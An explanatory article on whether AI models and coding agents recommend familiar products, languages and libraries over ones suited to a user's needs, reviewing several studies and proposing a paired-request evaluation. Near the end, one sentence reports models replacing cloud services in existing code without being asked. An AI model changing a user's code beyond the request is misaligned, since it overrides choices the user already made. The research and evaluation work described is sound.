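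No such fall appeared in the training experiments, where more copies either kept adding to the effect or stopped making much difference. The fall also depends on an unnatural prompt, since a web page rarely repeats a product's name 30 times in a row. Wang measured the probability of a single next word, so the results do not show whether a page would lose a recommendation by mentioning its product too often.

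## When one option suits the user better

A model can tell which product is better from a list of ratings and prices, but most requests don't include one. A parent who wants a car for six people and snowy roads needs the model to recall which cars seat six and work out whether all-wheel drive matters. A model that picks a familiar name instead can go wrong in three ways.

A model that favors an item because it appeared often in training may overlook one that fits the request better. For example, two running shoes can be equally good for most people, while only one comes in a width that suits this user.

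The model may also get wrong a fact that is the same for every user. For example, Chan and colleagues' small models favoured the country that was mentioned more often, and Churina and colleagues' models gave false answers drawn from text seen late in training.

Finally, the model may treat two options as interchangeable when they only look alike. For example, a program can store results for quick reuse in its own memory or in Redis, a separate database that several programs can share. Either works if the program runs as a single process, but only Redis works if it runs on several machines that need the same stored results.

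### Advice on cars, laptops and headphones

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, tested seven models on 800 requests about cars, 800 about laptops and 226 about headphones, all posted on Reddit in early 2019. Each model answered each request three times, and the researchers compared the answers with the products that other Reddit users named in their replies.

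Between 15% and 27% of the models' recommendations matched a product in the replies, depending on the model and the type of product. Only 4% to 10% matched the top product, usually the one in the highest-scoring comment.

These figures are not error rates, because a community's favourite may not suit the user. In a larger set of 1,465 car requests, 82% of the top products each came from a single comment. The software that extracted product names also picked up products that people had criticised. An AI-assisted review traced 197 extracted headphone names to their comments and found that only 52 were clear endorsements of a specific product. Another 30 were mentions without endorsement, and 71 were fragments such as "Sony is" or not products at all. Some of the laptop comments contained links that looked like paid referrals.

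Checking facts about the products avoids this problem. Hallak and colleagues took 149 car requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission and compared 3,129 answers with official records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that 356 recommended cars met the requirement and 34 did not. Half of the 34 came from Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8. They did not settle the other 2,739 answers, often because the exact version of the car was unclear, so 34 is a minimum. They also do not report whether the unsuitable cars were better known than suitable ones, so it is unclear whether familiarity caused the mistakes.

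### Recalling a product and picking it

A model can miss a suitable product because it doesn't generate it as an option, or because it generates it but picks another. To separate these two causes, Hallak and colleagues had models list up to 40 products for a request, then choose one from the list three times. The table shows how often the list included a product from the Reddit replies, and how often the model picked such a product when the list included one.

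| Product | Llama-70B: on the list | Llama-70B: picked if listed | GPT-5.4: on the list | GPT-5.4: picked if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 77% | 27% | 81% | 31% |
| Laptops | 95% | 47% | 90% | 25% |
| Headphones | 57% | 39% | 65% | 24% |

For laptops, nearly all the disagreement with the community arises when the model picks. For headphones, the model also often fails to list any of the community's products.

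A user's needs can shift the probabilities towards a less obvious product without changing the model's answer. In 156 car requests, Llama-70B left the product the researchers were tracking off its list 69 times. In 28 of those cases, adding the request had made the product's name more probable, but not enough to put it on the list.

Hallak and colleagues also describe 19 ways in which advice can fail, from misreading a requirement to contradicting its own explanation. They can't say which are most common, because their automatic checks are unreliable. The check for invented facts about the user flagged at least 59 of 100 answers from every model, but in a small sample it agreed with an AI-assisted reading of the answers only 36% of the time. Giving Llama-70B a list of the facts in the request did not improve its agreement with the community's products, which was 22.9% without the list and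 22.0% with it.

### Choosing from a supplied list

In another test, the researchers listed five products, one from the community's replies and four popular ones. They first asked which was best in general, then gave the user's request and asked which was best for that user. They added requests from two Stack Exchange sites where people ask for software and hardware recommendations. The last column shows the result of always picking the least popular of the five without reading the request.

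| Type of product | GPT-5.4, best in general | GPT-5.4, best for this user | Least popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5% | 59% | 86% |
| Laptops | 16% | 54% | 64% |
| Headphones | 38% | 54% | 88% |
| Software | 2% | 97% | 97% |
| Hardware | 2% | 95% | 98% |

GPT-5.4 mostly passed over the community's product when it knew nothing about the user and chose it far more often when it knew something. All four models tested this way showed the same pattern. But the rule in the last column matched or beat GPT-5.4 on every type of product, so a high score doesn't require understanding what the user needs. The software test may have been particularly easy because almost every request came with the same few popular programs, many of which were probably irrelevant to it.

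Hallak and colleagues then removed popularity as a clue. For 94 car requests, they paired a car from the replies with another whose number of mentions was within a factor of two. The car from the replies was mentioned more often in exactly half of the pairs. They showed each model every pair in both orders, with the real request, another user's request or no request. The model could also answer that the cars were equally suitable, that neither was suitable or that it had too little information.

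| Model | Chose the community's car, real request | Chose it, another user's request | Share of actual picks that were the community's car, real request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen-80B | 37% | 9% | 55% |
| Llama-70B | 29% | 6% | 55% |

Giving the models the real request instead of a wrong one raised their agreement with the community's choice by 23 to 31 percentage points. Most of the increase came from cases where a model had declined to choose when given the wrong request, which was often for a different type of car. Switches from one car to the other contributed at most 4 points. When a model picked a car, it matched the community's choice only slightly more than half the time, and only Claude's share was clearly above 50%. The models can detect when a car is irrelevant to a request, but this test gives little evidence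 that they can rank two plausible cars as the community would.

When the user made no request, three of the models always answered that they had too little information. Qwen-80B did so in 179 of 188 trials and called the cars equally suitable in the rest. In the skincare experiments, models had to recommend something and almost always chose the known brand. Some of a brand name's apparent effect may come from requiring the models to choose, although the car pairs also had no obvious favourite.

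### Programming languages and libraries

Requirements are clearer in programming than in car buying. A trading system that must react within microseconds needs a fast language, and Python is slow compared with C++ or Rust. But Python is one of the most widely used languages, so a model that favors popular options may choose it.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) chose five projects that they considered a poor match for Python and had each of eight models write the initial code for each project 100 times. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024 or earlier. Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust.

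The choice of language did vary with the project. Seven of the eight models mostly used Python for the low-latency trading platform, but only two did for a web server that handles many requests at once, while five mostly used JavaScript. JavaScript is common in web servers, so the models may have chosen languages by their popularity for each type of project rather than by speed.

The researchers judged Python to be the worse choice based on general properties of the languages, and did not compare the speed of finished programs. A developer might still reasonably write a first version in Python and replace the slow parts later.

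The models' own advice weakens that defence. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank the best languages for the same projects, the models rarely put Python near the top. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. They could evidently rank another language higher, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their choice. This gap resembles Parikh's finding that models name one brand and recommend another. It could have a similar cause, since requests for code and for advice resemble different kinds of training text.

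The evidence on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, is less clear. Twist and colleagues gave the models 305 Python tasks whose reference solutions do not use NumPy, a library for numerical work. The models used it in answers to 192 of them. But they had been instructed to use an external library, and a solution that differs from the reference is not necessarily worse. For web servers, the models used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, much faster. Because stars measure popularity, this result indicates that the models chose an older, popular library more often than one that was gaining popularity, but it does not show that Flask was the wrong choice.

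### Coding agents in existing projects

Coding agents, which can read and edit a whole project, seem to choose from a wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five agents submitted to public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, whereas no model in the earlier benchmark used more than 39.

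Twist and Zhang suggest that access to the whole project encourages this variety. But much of it may come from the projects themselves. Only 1.3% of the submissions added a library to a project's list of requirements, so the agents were mostly using tools that someone had already chosen. Following an existing choice is often right, because a second library for the same job makes a project harder to maintain. However, we can learn little from it about what an agent would choose in a new project.

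In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Amplifying (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Claude Fable 5 model on four small starter projects and made requests such as "add caching" without naming a tool. Amplifying sells such tests to software makers. The agent's most common choice changed with the project in 13 of 20 categories. Some of these changes were unavoidable because many tools work with only one programming language, but others reflected a real difference in needs. For sending email, the agent usually chose a paid service in a project whose hosting could not keep a mail connection open, and wrote its own code in one whose server could.

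For caching, too, the agent usually chose something other than Redis, the familiar option. It mentioned Redis in 96% of its answers but made it the main choice in only 21%, and it wrote its own in-memory cache in 57%. In one answer, it explained that an in-memory cache suited a program running as a single process. All 16 hand-written caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement, so the agent treated the two as substitutes only while the project stayed small.

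But passing over the best-known product is not always good judgement. The agent also wrote its own login system in 64% of the answers about authentication, where a mistake can expose users' accounts. Amplifying advises developers to review those choices, but it did not test whether any of them worked better than the alternatives.

A model can also override a choice the user has already made. According to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), an earlier study found that models favour particular cloud providers and sometimes replace the services in existing code without being asked.

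### When popularity is evidence of quality

Popularity can be a reasonable guide to quality, but how much it should count depends on how it came about. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The prior odds are the odds that shoe A suits the user better than shoe B before we look at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if A were better, divided by how probable it would be if B were better.

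Suppose the prior odds are even and we find twelve texts, nine recommending A and three recommending B. In the best case, twelve runners tried both shoes and wrote independently, and each had a 60% chance of preferring the better shoe. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. The likelihood ratio is

$$1.5^{9-3} \approx 11.4,$$

so the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 92%.

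Now suppose that the nine texts are copies of one runner's review and the other three are copies of another's. Then we have only one opinion for each shoe, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Or suppose A's maker paid for the nine texts and would have done so whichever shoe was better. Then those texts carry no information, and the three independent votes for B give a likelihood ratio of $1.5^{-3} \approx 0.3$.

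| Where the twelve texts came from | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent runners | 11.4 | 92% |
| Two runners' reviews, copied nine and three times | 1 | 50% |
| Nine paid texts for A, three independent runners for B | 0.3 | 23% |

A model that learned only the frequencies in these texts, like the one trained on the toy corpus, would give A a probability of 75% in all three cases. A real model might learn to give less weight to text that reads like advertising, but none of the experiments here tests this.

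Paid and copied text may become more common. Monaco and colleagues describe the growing practice of rewriting web pages so that AI systems recommend them. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every seller has a reason to do it whatever its rivals do, even though it makes search less useful for everyone.

Even genuine popularity mainly reflects what suits the average buyer. Suppose shoe A is best for four in five runners and shoe B is best for the rest. For a user who gives no details, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. Another user says she runs on muddy trails. If 5% of the runners A suits best would say this, compared with 60% of those B suits best, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.6, or 1/12. The odds fall to 4/12, which gives A a 25% chance of being the better shoe for her. A good adviser would recommend A to the user who gave no details and B to the trail runner, so a model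 that defaults to the popular brand when it knows nothing about the user is not necessarily biased.

Popularity can also make a product more useful. Twist and colleagues point out that widely used libraries tend to be well maintained and compatible with other software, and that relying on them often produces more reliable code. A user who depends on a model to write her code also benefits from a library that the model uses well.

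Models do not always write their best code with the most popular library. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, scored code that six models wrote with 170 Python libraries. Scores differed significantly in about 11% of the pairs of competing libraries, and the better library usually varied from model to model. For example, GPT-4o's code for converting a map file from one coordinate system to another scored 90 with GDAL and 49 with Shapely, although the two libraries have similar numbers of GitHub stars.

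GDAL and Shapely are not full substitutes for this task, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as similar tools. Shapely works with geometric shapes and relies largely on other packages to read files and convert coordinates. The low score may therefore reflect the tool's poor fit for the task as well as the model's skill with it.

### Changing the need and keeping the names

A single recommendation can't show whether a model is following popularity or the user's needs, because the popular product is often the right one. An evaluator can test this with two requests that offer the same two products but describe users with different needs. For example, one user might run on roads, where the well-known shoe is better, and the other on trails, where the specialist shoe is better. The table gives three invented results.

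| Model | Picks the well-known shoe for the road runner | Picks it for the trail runner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the need | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Follows both | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Follows the name | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The three models look identical on the road runner's request alone. The change between the columns measures how much the user's need affects a model's choice. If a model still often picks the well-known shoe when the other clearly suits the user better, that is evidence of bias.

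The test works only if the evaluator knows which product suits each user. That judgement should come from specifications or from experts who have tried both products, not from a count of online mentions. Both requests should also be for the same type of product. Otherwise a model can score well by rejecting irrelevant options, as happened with the shuffled car requests. Across all the tests, the less popular product should be the right answer half the time, so that always picking it scores no better than guessing.

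The evaluator should also try a change that shouldn't matter, such as the runner's home town. If changing the home town alters the pick as often as changing the terrain does, the model is responding to any change in wording rather than to what the runner needs.

A model that sticks with the well-known shoe might not know that the other has a better grip on mud. The evaluator can add that fact to the prompt and ask again. If the model now switches, it didn't know. If it stays with the well-known shoe even though it can state that the other one is better for trails, the name is the more likely explanation.
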